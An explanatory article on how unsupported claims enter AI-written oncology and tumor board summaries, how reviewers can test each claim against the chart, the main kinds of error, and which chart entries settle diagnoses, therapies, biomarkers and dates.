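# Unsupported clinical claims in AI-written oncology summaries: how to find them and why accuracy outranks style

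## What an oncology summary does and how false statements get into it

An oncology summary is a short account of a cancer patient's history and present condition. Clinicians read it before the patient's full medical record, and sometimes instead of it. The full record, or chart, holds visit notes, pathology reports on tissue samples, imaging reports, laboratory and genetic results, and orders for drugs and tests. Cancer charts grow long because treatment can last for years and involve several hospitals. In *VISTA Architect*, Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues (2026) converted the charts of thoracic cancer patients at Stanford into databases with an entry for each visit, note, measurement, drug and scan. The median patient had 3,608 entries, and a quarter had more than 11,000.

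Until recently, people always wrote the summary, but now a large language model often does. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation. When it is given clinical notes and an instruction to summarize them, the likely continuation is a summary. The notes strongly influence the choice of words, but so does what the model learned in training, and no built-in step checks a finished sentence against the notes.

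Oncology summaries have different readers and uses. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) lists chart review, handoffs between clinicians, transfers of care and preparation for talking with patients. In radiation oncology, *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes* describes summaries for the planners and therapists who prepare a patient's planning scan. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, Park, Sather and colleagues (2026) surveyed a clinic where physician assistants write up each new patient before the surgeon's consultation. Half of the surgeons who answered said they read the write-up before looking at the chart, and the other half said they sometimes did. A mistake in the write-up can therefore affect how the surgeon interprets the chart.

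### The tumor board summary

The most demanding use is the tumor board, a meeting at which cancer specialists discuss a patient's case and recommend the next step. The patient is not in the room. Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, worked with oncologists from several institutions to define four parts that cover most of what boards use:

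- The description is a paragraph on who the patient is, with age, cancer stage, other illnesses and often the question for the board.
- The oncological history is a dated timeline of treatments, important test results and changes in health.
- Supporting data are dated excerpts from reports, or images and graphs of laboratory values.
- Considered options are possible next steps with a reason for each, sometimes with links to publications or clinical trials.

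The description, history and supporting data condense information already in the chart, but an option may be a new idea. Yim and colleagues treat options as a separate task.

Estimates of how long it takes to prepare a case differ widely. Yim and colleagues give a range from 5 minutes to an hour or more, depending on the hospital, the cancer and the physician's own record-keeping. Kiiskinen and colleagues put it at 15 to 30 minutes per clinician. Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025) describe Microsoft's software for preparing cases in *Demo*. They cite means of 81.7 minutes for radiologists and 144 for pathologists but don't say whether these cover one patient or a whole meeting. Even on the lower figures, a physician with several cases can spend hours on preparation, which makes a machine-written draft appealing.

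Clinicians already use AI to summarize patient charts every day. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, says its summary feature is used over 16 million times a month across all specialties. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Stanford chat tool that works on the patient's chart had 1,075 trained users and 23,000 sessions in its first three months. Summaries were the most frequent request. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected its healthcare chatbot to Epic records in September 2026, with UCSF Health as a pilot partner.

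Tumor boards are further behind. Stanford is the clearest case of routine use. The hospital has deployed automated summaries for its thoracic board and continues to monitor them, according to Ellis-Caleo, Keyes and colleagues in *Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board*. The Mayo Clinic tested Microsoft's software on past cases in a staged environment, and *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* concludes that the results do not establish readiness for routine care. A 2026 review, *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, calls the same software an integration prototype.

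### Claims, entailment, precision and recall

To judge a summary, a reader has to split it into claims, which are statements that can each be checked as true or false on their own. The phrase "stage IIIA adenocarcinoma of the right lower lobe, resected in March 2024, PD-L1 negative" contains six claims: the stage, the tumor type, the site, the operation, its date, and the PD-L1 result. PD-L1 is a protein that serves as a biomarker, a measured feature of a tumor that guides treatment. Its level helps doctors decide on immunotherapy.

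The chart supports a claim when something in the chart, if true, means the claim must also be true. An operative note that records the removal of the right lower lobe supports the claim that the patient has had lung surgery. It does not support the claim that the surgeon removed all of the tumor, even if surgeons usually do. Any other claim is unsupported, including one that has no basis in the chart, conflicts with it, or states a suspicion as fact. People often call such claims hallucinations, but *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses that word more broadly, for any misleading medical content from a model, including errors about medicine in general. Because a summary is judged against the chart, a statement can be true of the patient and still be unsupported.

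Two fractions describe a whole summary:

precision = supported claims in the summary ÷ all claims in the summary

recall = needed facts that the summary contains ÷ all needed facts

If a summary makes 20 claims and the chart supports 19 of them, its precision is 0.95. If an oncologist lists 25 facts the board needs and the summary includes 15 of them, its recall is 0.60. Either measure can change without the other, so a very short summary can have perfect precision but contain too few of the needed facts to be useful.

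Precision also depends on the text a summary is checked against. Blondeel and colleagues compared their software's summaries with clinicians' shorter ones and got a precision of 0.45. When they checked the same output against the patients' notes, the notes supported 96.3% of the claims. Most of the apparent errors in the first comparison were details from the chart that the clinicians had chosen to leave out.

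### From chart to summary

Errors can start before any model runs, when staff or software collect the records. Much of a cancer patient's workup happens at another hospital, and the results arrive as faxes and scanned files. Gallagher (2026), in *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says*, reports that faxes remain a primary way for hospitals and practices to exchange information. If a report never arrives, nothing in the model's input shows that it exists. Panelist Puneeth Indurlal of the American Oncology Network said that when software cannot find a biomarker result, it should flag the gap and request the result rather than treat the biomarker as negative.

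Next, the records have to fit into the model. Every model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) tested an Epic tool on general patients. The tool had a limit of 8,192 tokens for input and output together, and one physician complained that it had summarized only two notes. It ran on a model from March 2023, and Kahl and colleagues point out that a newer one, GPT-5.1, accepts 400,000 tokens.

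Some cancer charts are still too long to give a model in full. For two of their datasets, Yim and colleagues gave the models the 30 most recent notes. For a third, they used the most recent notes up to 100,000 tokens, and for Stanford's cases they used notes from a 180-day window. Rules like these drop the oldest records first. This suits patients with a new complaint better than patients with cancer, whose original pathology reports and first genetic tests may be years old. If those records are dropped, the model has only what later notes repeat from them. When Yim and colleagues examined summaries with low completeness scores, they traced the low scores to input files that the limit had excluded.

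A larger input limit helps only partly. Kiiskinen and colleagues cite evidence that models get worse at reasoning about time as the input grows. Some systems, including Stanford's chat tool, split an over-long chart into chunks and process them in parallel. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) measured the effect of chunking on a related task, rewording long clinical notes. With chunking, one model kept 79% of the facts instead of 31%, but the share of its statements that the original supported fell from 90% to 87%. A model given only part of a note may write something plausible in place of information from another part.

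Many systems use retrieval to give the model only part of the chart. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then selects the passages closest to the question. Closeness in meaning is a poor guide to clinical importance. *MedBeads* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory result that makes a drug unsafe but shares almost no words with the prescription. It also points out that a diagnosis doctors have since retracted still closely matches a search for that diagnosis.

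Park and colleagues' breast surgery pilot used retrieval over scanned outside records. Clinicians complained that summaries lacked whole sections of imaging reports and listed tests as pending when the finished report was in the file. They also said one summary described the axilla (the armpit, where breast cancer often spreads first) as negative although none of the studies had examined it. Park and colleagues did not trace each mistake to its cause, so some may have arisen in the writing rather than the search. Still, listing a finished test as pending is what one would expect if the search found the note ordering the test but missed the result.

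Retrieving more notes does not always prevent false statements. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), clinical experts who used a model to extract facts from notes found that irrelevant notes slowed the model and sometimes led to spurious output.

Even the right notes may conflict. For example, one clinician might write "possible liver metastasis", another might write "liver metastases" a week later, and a biopsy might then find a benign lesion. Copying text between notes makes this worse, because an early impression can reappear in note after note and look like independent confirmation. In the survey by Park and colleagues, 6 of 15 clinicians said they paste imaging and pathology reports into their own notes when they can. The experts in *"I Know Where to Look"* encountered many conflicting extractions and had no solution for them. Their model also could not count a patient's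 metastases across notes.

As models write more of the notes, they also begin to receive notes written by other models as input. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) studies how later models are affected when AI has lengthened a note or stated a diagnosis in it too firmly. For one such model, overall quality scores hardly differed between distorted summaries and neutrally reworded ones, so this kind of distortion may be hard to spot from those scores.

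Summaries can also get dates wrong. The date on a chart entry is normally the day someone wrote it, and Kiiskinen and colleagues note that the event itself may have happened months, years or even decades earlier. If a consultation note from May 2026 mentions a lobectomy in 2019, a summary that uses the note's date places the operation seven years too late. A milder mistake is to present an old event as new. *TrajOnco* (2026), a system that looks for early signs of cancer in patient records, made 11 errors in a sample of 113 events. Five were timing errors, typically an event labeled "new" that an earlier note had already recorded.

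The last source of false statements is the model's own text generation. When the input omits a detail, the model is most likely to write whatever is usual in such cases. *TrajOnco* wrote "fasting glucose test" when the record did not show whether the patient had fasted. The models in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes* sometimes supplied names and dates that were missing from the original notes because identifying details had been removed. These additions are hard to catch because many glucose tests are fasting tests and every real note has a date. Errors can also occur when the input is complete. Kahl and colleagues describe a summary that listed a patient's heart valve narrowing as "moderate" when the cardiology note listed it as "severe".

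Yim and colleagues describe a case in which missing records led one of Google's Gemma models to a very different recommendation from the tumor board's. The board had recommended examining the patient's upper digestive tract with an upper endoscopy and an endoscopic ultrasound with biopsy. The model had to work out the recommendation from the patient's records, but it had received only a single old report. It produced a plan for stage IV prostate cancer: hormone-blocking treatment, radiation to the prostate and lymph nodes, genetic testing and bone density monitoring. The plan was internally consistent and might have been sound for a different patient.

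The model was making a recommendation, but a summarizer works from the same records, and the same gap would cause errors in a summary. Yim and colleagues do not say whether the old report mentioned advanced prostate cancer. If it did not, the model made up the disease. If it did, a summary could repeat the report accurately but present an old illness as the current problem and omit the reason the board ordered an endoscopy. A reviewer who compared that summary only with the text the model had received would find nothing wrong with it.

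## Deciding whether a statement is unsupported

A reviewer has to compare a summary with the whole chart, not just the model's input. Because charts keep growing, only what the chart held on the day of the summary counts. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), oncologists worked under a similar rule when they answered questions from the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. They were told to abstain if the documents up to a fixed cutoff date did not clearly support an answer.

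### Testing one claim

Four questions settle most claims:

1. Is the claim about this patient or about medicine in general?
2. Which entry in the chart does it rest on?
3. If that entry is true, must every detail of the claim be true as well?
4. Does any other entry, especially a later one, correct or replace it?

Reviewers find many errors at the third question, because a claim can match an entry on its subject but differ on a detail. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) sets a strict standard for an LLM judge, a language model used to grade text. The evidence must state every meaningful detail or unambiguously paraphrase it, and clinical plausibility doesn't count as support. The judge must check negation, status, quantities, units, dates and qualifiers, and quote the evidence exactly for each claim it accepts. Human reviewers can adopt the quotation requirement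 too.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks claims against hospital notes. One summary stated that a patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". His notes record both the septic shock and the intubation, but no entry links the two, and according to the notes doctors intubated him for procedures. The software marks such a claim Not Supported, the verdict for claims that the record contradicts or only partly supports. It marks claims about matters absent from the record Not Addressed.

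Negative claims need extra care. *TRACER* (2026) describes a system that writes hourly reports on hospital patients. An audit of ten reports found that every claim naming a medication matched the record on drug, dose, route and minute. Yet three reports stated that the patient had received no medication during an hour when the record showed a dose. A reviewer checking "no brain metastases" has to search the whole chart for brain metastases and then find a scan that excluded them. If the reviewer finds neither, the chart supports only the weaker claim that no brain metastases are recorded.

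### Support by the chart and truth about medicine

Researchers distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with a source text, from factuality, which is truth about the world. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) trace this distinction to earlier work on news summaries. Examples from Kim and colleagues' taxonomy show the difference. Prescribing amoxicillin to a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy conflicts with that patient's data, whereas recommending "Penmerol" is wrong for any patient because the drug does not exist.

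A statement can be medically plausible but unsupported by the patient's chart. "The patient takes osimertinib 80 mg daily" describes a standard dose of a real lung cancer drug, but it is unsupported if the chart has no record of osimertinib. The chart can also support a statement that is medically wrong. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) give the example of telling a patient with a newly diagnosed seizure to continue driving, which they label medically incorrect. If a doctor's note contained that advice, a summary repeating it would still be faithful to the chart.

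Their labeling protocol treats the source text as the only truth about the patient but allows general advice, such as "Please take your medications as prescribed". That exception makes sense for the summaries they studied, which patients take home from the hospital. A tumor board summary is almost entirely claims about one person, so the exception will seldom apply there.

Hegselmann and colleagues note that doctors writing summaries often include things they know but never documented, and that these usually aren't errors. When Blondeel and colleagues compared what clinicians had said at tumor boards with the patients' notes, the notes supported only 75.1% of the facts. Part of the gap arose because some documents had been dropped from the dataset when identifying details were removed. Other facts, such as fatigue during a chemotherapy cycle, may have come from talking with the patient. A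 reviewer can ask a clinician where such a fact came from. A model that worked only from the chart had no other source of information about the patient, so a statement the chart doesn't support deserves more suspicion in the model's summary than in a clinician's.

### Kinds of unsupported claim

Published schemes divide these errors differently. Hegselmann and colleagues use eleven labels. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) grade inaccuracy and hallucination separately in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) groups fabrication, misquotation and information nobody provided under "faithfulness to the evidence". Six kinds of error cover most cases in cancer summaries.

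A fabrication is a statement about something that appears nowhere in the chart. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of second opinions written by language models, restricts the term to clinically significant matters that a report presents as established, such as laboratory findings that are absent from the case but used as the basis for a diagnosis. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found many fabrications when they ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, programs that write a visit note from a conversation. In one recording, the patient's name was inaudible, and the note named the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. In another, the answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy.

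A contradiction is a statement that conflicts with the chart. In the same study, one patient reported inflamed knees, and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both.

A wrong attribute is a false detail about a real event or finding, such as its date, dose, side or gene variant. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which tested summaries of stroke procedures, the wrong side of the body accounted for 44.74% of all hallucinations. Fox and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note listed 500 mg four times a day, half the maximum dose. Another note attributed a cancer to the patient's mother when it was the maternal grandmother who had it. A detail also counts as an error if the source never gave it. Hegselmann and colleagues mark "5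 mg" as an error when the source names the drug without a dose.

Overstated certainty means reporting something suspected as confirmed, or something planned as done. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a patient with chest pain for "maybe a year" and no earlier heart tests. The doctor orders an EKG and probably a stress test. The note reads "Stable angina, awaiting workup", although the tests were meant to establish whether the patient had angina. Radiology reports often use phrases such as "suspicious for" and "cannot exclude", and a summary that drops one of them presents a possibility as a finding.

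A statement has the wrong status when it confuses planned, current and completed care. In Fox and colleagues' sample, an EKG that the patient still had to arrange was recorded as performed that day, and a choice between two antibiotics was recorded as two prescriptions. One doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the idea, but the note recorded the splint as applied. Planned care reported as done can be labelled either wrong status or overstated certainty. Listing a drug as current after the patient has stopped it is only a wrong status.

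An outdated fact was once correct, but a later entry has replaced it. "Stage II" may match the first oncology note but be wrong for a patient whose cancer has since spread. "Stage II at diagnosis in 2023" is still supported because it includes the date. The fourth question is mainly meant to catch these errors, because a search that stops at the first matching entry will miss the later one.

Some kinds of alleged error are easier to judge from the text than others. Fox and colleagues had two AI reviewers assess 5,898 possible errors, with a third to break ties, and told them to reject any allegation they could reasonably rebut. The reviewers upheld 32.2% of the alleged wrong doses and values and 24.6% of the alleged fabrications, but only 4.5% of the allegations that a note had presented a plan or possibility as done or definite. Reviewers can check a dose directly against the source, whereas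 they have to interpret how firmly a doctor meant a remark.

### Omissions

An omission is a clinically important fact in the chart that the summary leaves out. The four questions cannot find omissions because each question starts from a claim in the summary. *TRACER* acknowledges this limit for its audit, as do Chung and colleagues for their software. An omission lowers recall and is fixed by adding text, whereas an unsupported claim lowers precision and is fixed by correcting or deleting it. Automated graders can confuse the two. Fox and colleagues cite a project of the UK medicines regulator in which an LLM judge treated omissions from radiology impressions as a lack of grounding, although radiologists distinguished between them.

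The one borderline case is a missing qualifier, which belongs with the unsupported claims. Leaving an adrenal nodule out of a summary is an omission, but mentioning the nodule without the words "suspicious for" makes a claim that the chart does not support.

### How much inference to allow

The strict standard in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* does not allow conclusions that a doctor would draw but nobody wrote down. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by the research team at Augnito, a clinical software vendor, argues that this misjudges clinical writing. Suppose a patient has burning stomach pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen daily for six months. The doctor may never say "peptic ulcer disease", but it belongs in the note as a working diagnosis. A checker that counts it as a hallucination would push developers toward models that leave out useful reasoning.

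Augnito's team had a language model write visit notes from 100 anonymized conversations between physicians and patients in a range of specialties. An LLM judge then checked the notes in two configurations. In the literal configuration, it flagged anything the conversation did not state outright. In the second, it also accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names, standard summary phrases and medically reasonable inferences. There it could consult medical vocabularies, compared each claim with facts from every section of the note, and was to call a claim hallucinated only as a last resort. It still had to reject drugs, doses, tests and procedures with no basis in the conversation, diagnoses that the symptoms did not suggest, and contradictions.

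The literal judge's average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The inference-aware judge's was 9.1%, close to the 10.4% from human annotators.

These numbers show that an overly literal checker raises many false alarms, but they overstate the role of inference. The literal judge rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril, and "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting". Both are unambiguous paraphrases, which even a strict standard should accept. Augnito's team changed the treatment of synonyms and inference, the reference material and the search all at once, and does not report how much each change contributed to the drop. The judge and the humans could also have similar averages without flagging the same claims.

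The paper's sample note shows how easily a permissive reading misses errors. The note describes a "54-year-old male", but nobody in the conversation gives an age. It also records a "15 pack-year history" of smoking, meaning packs per day multiplied by years, but the patient said only that he smoked for about fifteen years. The paper's claim-by-claim comparison covers neither statement. It accepts "in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, although the conversation contains no vital signs. The paper also credits both judges with catching two hallucinations, a family history of colorectal cancer and a sulfonamide allergy, that are not in the printed note.

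The two sides conflict directly on whether to accept a diagnosis when the doctor has only just ordered tests. *Beyond Literal Summarization* accepts peptic ulcer disease (PUD) in that situation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* rejects stable angina, because the tests are meant to establish the diagnosis. Much of the conflict disappears if the writer keeps hedges such as "likely". Augnito's table of acceptable inferences has "Likely PUD", but the sample note drops the "likely".

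Inference is harder to justify in an oncology summary than in a visit note. A doctor first records an interpretation in the visit note, and can correct the draft because they saw the patient. By the time someone summarizes a cancer chart, pathologists, radiologists and oncologists have already written down their interpretations. If none of them called a nodule a metastasis, the tumor board needs to know that.

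Still, a ban on all inference would rule out much harmless and useful condensation. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries, allows paraphrase and synthesis across notes if they introduce no new facts and no stronger certainty. The distinction can be fine. Hegselmann and colleagues accept "Neurology evaluated your EEG" when the source mentions the evaluation but no specialty, yet reject "Neuro Epilepsy Service" in the same sentence. They also accept "daily" for a drug when the source gives only its common daily dose. That is reasonable in a leaflet for patients but risky in oncology, where physicians often reduce or delay doses because of side effects, so the usual schedule is poor evidence of what the patient received. For cancer summaries, *CARE*'s rule works best with the added requirement that every diagnosis, test result, drug, dose and date have a source entry that states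 it.

Fox and colleagues argue instead that no standard takes priority over the others, and that an error rate means little without the instruction behind it. They had one model review the same 1,295 possible errors twice. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject any accusation it could reasonably rebut, and 79.0% when told to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. This is a strong argument against comparing rates from different studies. A reviewer still has to choose a rule, though, and the choice can depend on what the summary is for.

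Clinicians also disagree when they have no agreed rule. In Chung and colleagues' study, three clinicians judged each claim. Their agreement was 88.5% for single claims from summaries written by a language model, but 34.0% for the claims that at least one of them had marked Not Supported. Agreement was lower partly because this smaller group excludes every claim that all three accepted. But agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the clinicians agreed little on which claims were unsupported.

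### Inference across notes and errors in the chart

Checking a claim against one note at a time can make a valid inference look unsupported when the evidence is spread across several notes. Blondeel and colleagues' software checked claims this way, and most of the few that failed were statements such as "the patient has undergone multiple resections". If two operative notes each record a different resection, together they prove the claim, so the right verdict is "supported". The reviewer has to make sure that the entries describe different things, because two scan reports that each mention one liver lesion may be about the same lesion.

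If a summary faithfully repeats an error from the chart and nothing else in the chart contradicts it, the claim is supported. Chung and colleagues warn that records contain misdiagnoses, miscommunication and outdated text that clinicians have copied forward, but their software treats everything in the record as true. A reviewer who knows the claim is wrong should report it as a chart error, because counting it against the summary would hide where the correction has to be made.

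Often, though, the chart also contains the correction. For example, a clinic note may list one gene variant and the laboratory report another. A summary that repeats the clinic note matches a chart entry but fails the fourth question. It should follow the laboratory report or, if the reviewer cannot tell which source is right, mention the conflict.

### An invented case

The following patient is invented. The chart has six relevant entries:

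- 12 January 2026, pathology: adenocarcinoma in a biopsy from the right upper lobe of the lung.
- 15 January, cytology: adenocarcinoma cells in the fluid around the right lung.
- 20 January, PET-CT scan: a left adrenal nodule "suspicious for metastasis".
- 26 January, genetic report: an insertion in exon 20 of the EGFR gene, and no other EGFR variant.
- 2 February, oncology note: newly diagnosed stage IV disease, no earlier cancer treatment, no biopsy of the adrenal nodule. The plan is carboplatin and pemetrexed, which are chemotherapy drugs, with amivantamab, an antibody that targets EGFR.
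- 9 February, infusion record: first doses of all three drugs.

A model writes this summary, which contains ten claims: "Stage IV adenocarcinoma of the right upper lobe with malignant pleural effusion. EGFR exon 19 deletion. Biopsy-proven adrenal metastasis. First-line carboplatin and pemetrexed with amivantamab, started 2 February 2026."

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer is lung adenocarcinoma | Supported | The pathology report states it. |
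| It is in the right upper lobe | Supported | The pathology report gives the site. |
| It is stage IV | Supported | The oncology note states it. |
| There is a malignant pleural effusion | Supported | "Malignant pleural effusion" is another name for cancer cells in the fluid around the lung. |
| The tumor has an EGFR exon 19 deletion | Unsupported: wrong attribute | The gene is right, but the report found an exon 20 insertion and no other EGFR variant. |
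| A biopsy proved an adrenal metastasis | Unsupported: overstated certainty | The scan raised a suspicion, and the oncology note records that there was no biopsy. |
| The patient received carboplatin and pemetrexed | Supported | The infusion record lists both. |
| The patient received amivantamab with them | Supported | The infusion record lists it on the same day. |
| This was first-line treatment | Supported by inference | No entry uses the term, but the disease was new and the patient had had no earlier cancer treatment. |
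| Treatment started on 2 February | Unsupported: wrong attribute | That is the date of the plan. The first doses came on 9 February. |

Precision is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.70, if the reviewer accepts "first-line". A reviewer who accepts only what the chart states or paraphrases would calculate 0.60.

All three wrong claims are medically plausible. Exon 19 deletions are among the most common EGFR mutations in lung cancer, although they call for different drugs. Lung cancer often spreads to the adrenal glands. The wrong date also appears in the chart, and a reviewer who searched for "2 February" would find an oncology note that names all three drugs. The reviewer would catch the mistake only by asking the third question, whether that entry makes the claim true.

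Small changes to the chart would alter some of the verdicts. Suppose a clinic note from before the summary listed "adrenal metastasis" in the patient's history, with no new test behind it. That entry would give the diagnosis some support, but the scan and the oncology note would still show that nobody had confirmed it, and "biopsy-proven" would have no support. Or suppose the oncology note did not mention earlier treatment. The only support for "first-line" would then be the absence of older treatment records. That is not enough for a patient referred from another hospital, so the claim would be unsupported until someone checked with that hospital.

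## Checking diagnoses, therapies, biomarkers and dates

Most claims that bear on a cancer treatment decision concern the diagnosis, the therapies so far, the biomarkers or the dates. Each of these facts appears many times in a long chart, often in different words, so a reviewer has to know which entry to trust. It is usually the entry written by the person who observed the finding or gave the treatment. Other entries repeat the fact second-hand or record only what someone planned.

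| Claim | Entry that settles it | Entry that often misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Type of tumor | Final diagnosis in the pathology report, with any addenda | Clinic note that repeats a provisional diagnosis |
| Stage | Dated staging entry that gives its components | Stage at first diagnosis, years earlier |
| Metastasis | Biopsy, or a scan report that states it without hedging | Scan report with "suspicious for" |
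| Infused drug | Infusion record | Treatment plan or order |
| Drug taken at home | Recent note that the patient is taking it | Medication list that still shows a stopped drug |
| Operation | Operative report | Note of a planned operation |
| Radiation | Radiation oncology's summary of the completed course | Referral or planning scan |
| Biomarker | Laboratory's molecular report | Note that shortens the result to "EGFR positive" |
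| Date | Date of the procedure, scan, specimen or first dose | Date of the note, report or upload |

Whether a summary describes the approved uses of the lung cancer drug osimertinib correctly can depend on the cancer's stage and the label's date. The FDA's April 2024 label, *TAGRISSO (osimertinib) tablets, for oral use*, listed four uses. Later versions add patients with stage III tumors that surgeons cannot remove.

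| Use | EGFR variant required | Specimen to test | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjuvant treatment, meaning after surgery to remove the tumor | Exon 19 deletion or L858R | Tumor | 3 years |
| First treatment of metastatic disease | Exon 19 deletion or L858R | Tumor or blood plasma | Until the cancer progresses |
| First treatment of locally advanced or metastatic disease, with chemotherapy | Exon 19 deletion or L858R | Tumor or blood plasma | Until the cancer progresses |
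| Metastatic disease that progressed on or after an earlier EGFR inhibitor | T790M | Tumor, or plasma if a biopsy is impossible | Until the cancer progresses |

A false statement about a patient's cancer stage, past operation, gene variant, earlier drug or start date could put the patient in the wrong row or in no row.

### Diagnosis, stage and metastasis

Cancer registrars read patients' charts and record each tumor for public statistics, so they regularly have to choose between conflicting entries. Dickie, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Solid Tumor Rules*, set out how US registrars should do this. For the histology of a lung tumor, meaning its type under the microscope, they rank the sources as follows:

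1. Tissue from the lung tumor itself
2. Loose cells from a needle sample or from fluid around the lung or heart
3. Tissue from a metastasis
4. Scans
5. Physicians' statements

Within a pathology report, addenda and comments take priority over the final diagnosis because they often contain the results of special stains and genetic tests. A summary based on the first version of the report can miss these results. Among physicians' statements, one that only mentions the cancer type ranks last, below a note that refers to the original pathology report.

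Even a genuine quotation from a pathology report can mislead. *How to Use the Histology Coding Rules*, an archived training page from the National Cancer Institute's registry program, SEER, explains why. Pathologists describe what they see slide by slide, then weigh all of it to reach a final diagnosis. They may leave out a more specific tumor type seen on only one slide because it does not represent the whole specimen. A model that picks up the slide description would report a diagnosis the pathologist chose not to make. If the pathologist later amends the diagnosis, the amended version replaces the original. SEER's *Pathology Report* directs registrars to look in the pathology report first for the part of the lung where the tumor began, and then in the operative report or imaging.

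Some registry rules do not suit a tumor board. When a patient receives drugs or radiation before surgery, registrars normally record the histology from before that treatment, because the treatment can change the tumor. A board may need the newest biopsy for the same reason. If two biopsies differ, the summary should give both, with dates.

Registrars also have to decide what hedged wording means. Dickie and colleagues class "likely", "favor" and "suspicious for" as ambiguous. A specific tumor type described that way counts only if a physician confirms it or treats the patient for it, or if it is the only diagnosis available. "Most likely", "probable" and "consistent with" count as definitive. But one of their lung rules requires confirmation or matching treatment when a report reads "non-small cell lung carcinoma consistent with adenocarcinoma". Since even specialists' rules treat "consistent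 with" inconsistently, a summary should keep the pathologist's wording.

Vague wording causes software to make errors too. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* tested models on synthetic breast cancer pathology reports. The best model filled in a field wrongly in 21 of 864 cases, typically because the text used a general term without giving the value.

The registry rules for histology do not cover stage, which doctors work out from three categories: T for the size and reach of the tumor, N for nearby lymph nodes and M for distant spread. *Multi-Task LLM with LoRA Fine-Tuning for Automated Cancer Staging and Biomarker Extraction* (2026) mentions the risk that a model will write "Stage 2" where a database requires "pT2", a T category from the pathology report. The paper treats this as an invalid format, but in a summary it would be a factual error. One of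 the invented patients in *VISTA Architect* has a T2b tumor, affected lymph nodes in the center of the chest and no distant spread, which makes the cancer stage IIIA.

A false metastasis can have larger consequences. It turns a patient who might have surgery, followed by up to three years of osimertinib, into one with metastatic disease and open-ended treatment. Balaji, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes*, asked models whether the notes of lung cancer patients at Emory University documented metastasis. They compared the answers with the cancer registry and then read the notes behind the mismatches. The best model, Google's MedGemma, differed from the registry on 23 of 116 patients:

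- In 9 cases, the notes clearly described metastatic cancer and the registry did not.
- In 6, the relevant notes were probably missing.
- In 6, the notes were ambiguous.
- In 2, the model was simply wrong.

A smaller model, GatorTron, had more difficulty with ambiguous notes. Ten of its 30 mismatches came from notes that used words such as "suspicious", "concerning" or "probable" and reported no test to confirm the finding.

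These results are a reason not to settle the question with a registry field. At Emory the field was missing or unknown for 54% of the 1,260 patients that Balaji and colleagues first identified, and it mainly reflects the disease at diagnosis, so later spread may not appear. Yes-or-no labels also hide uncertainty. When Balaji and colleagues' own annotators labeled a second set of notes, they had to mark an unconfirmed suspicion as negative. A summary can, and often should, use the word "suspected", since 157 of the 1,180 patients in *VISTA Architect* had a metastasis status of "unknown or suspected".

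### Therapies

A treatment usually appears in the chart first as a proposal, then as an order, and later as something the patient received. Nurses record infusions as they give them, so an infusion record can confirm the drug, dose and date. Tablets are harder to verify because patients take them at home. For osimertinib, a later note that the patient is taking it, or a series of pharmacy refills, is better evidence than a prescription, which shows only that a doctor ordered it.

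The reason a patient stopped a drug can matter as much as the drug's name. Under the FDA label, a patient who develops interstitial lung disease, a form of lung inflammation, must stop osimertinib permanently. If an electrocardiogram shows a delay in the heart's electrical recovery without dangerous symptoms, a patient can pause the drug and resume at 40 mg, half the usual dose. A summary that names the wrong side effect could wrongly rule out osimertinib or suggest restarting it when it is unsafe.

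Oncologists number successive treatments as lines of therapy, but charts often omit the number. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), software sorted treatment events by date, and a language model then grouped them into lines. Counting rules also differ. VISTA Architect's instructions allow a line to include planned surgery, so if a patient's cancer spreads after an operation, the next drug might be line 2 in VISTA Architect's timeline but "first-line treatment" of metastatic disease on the osimertinib label. Listing each treatment with its dates and the reason for the change avoids the problem.

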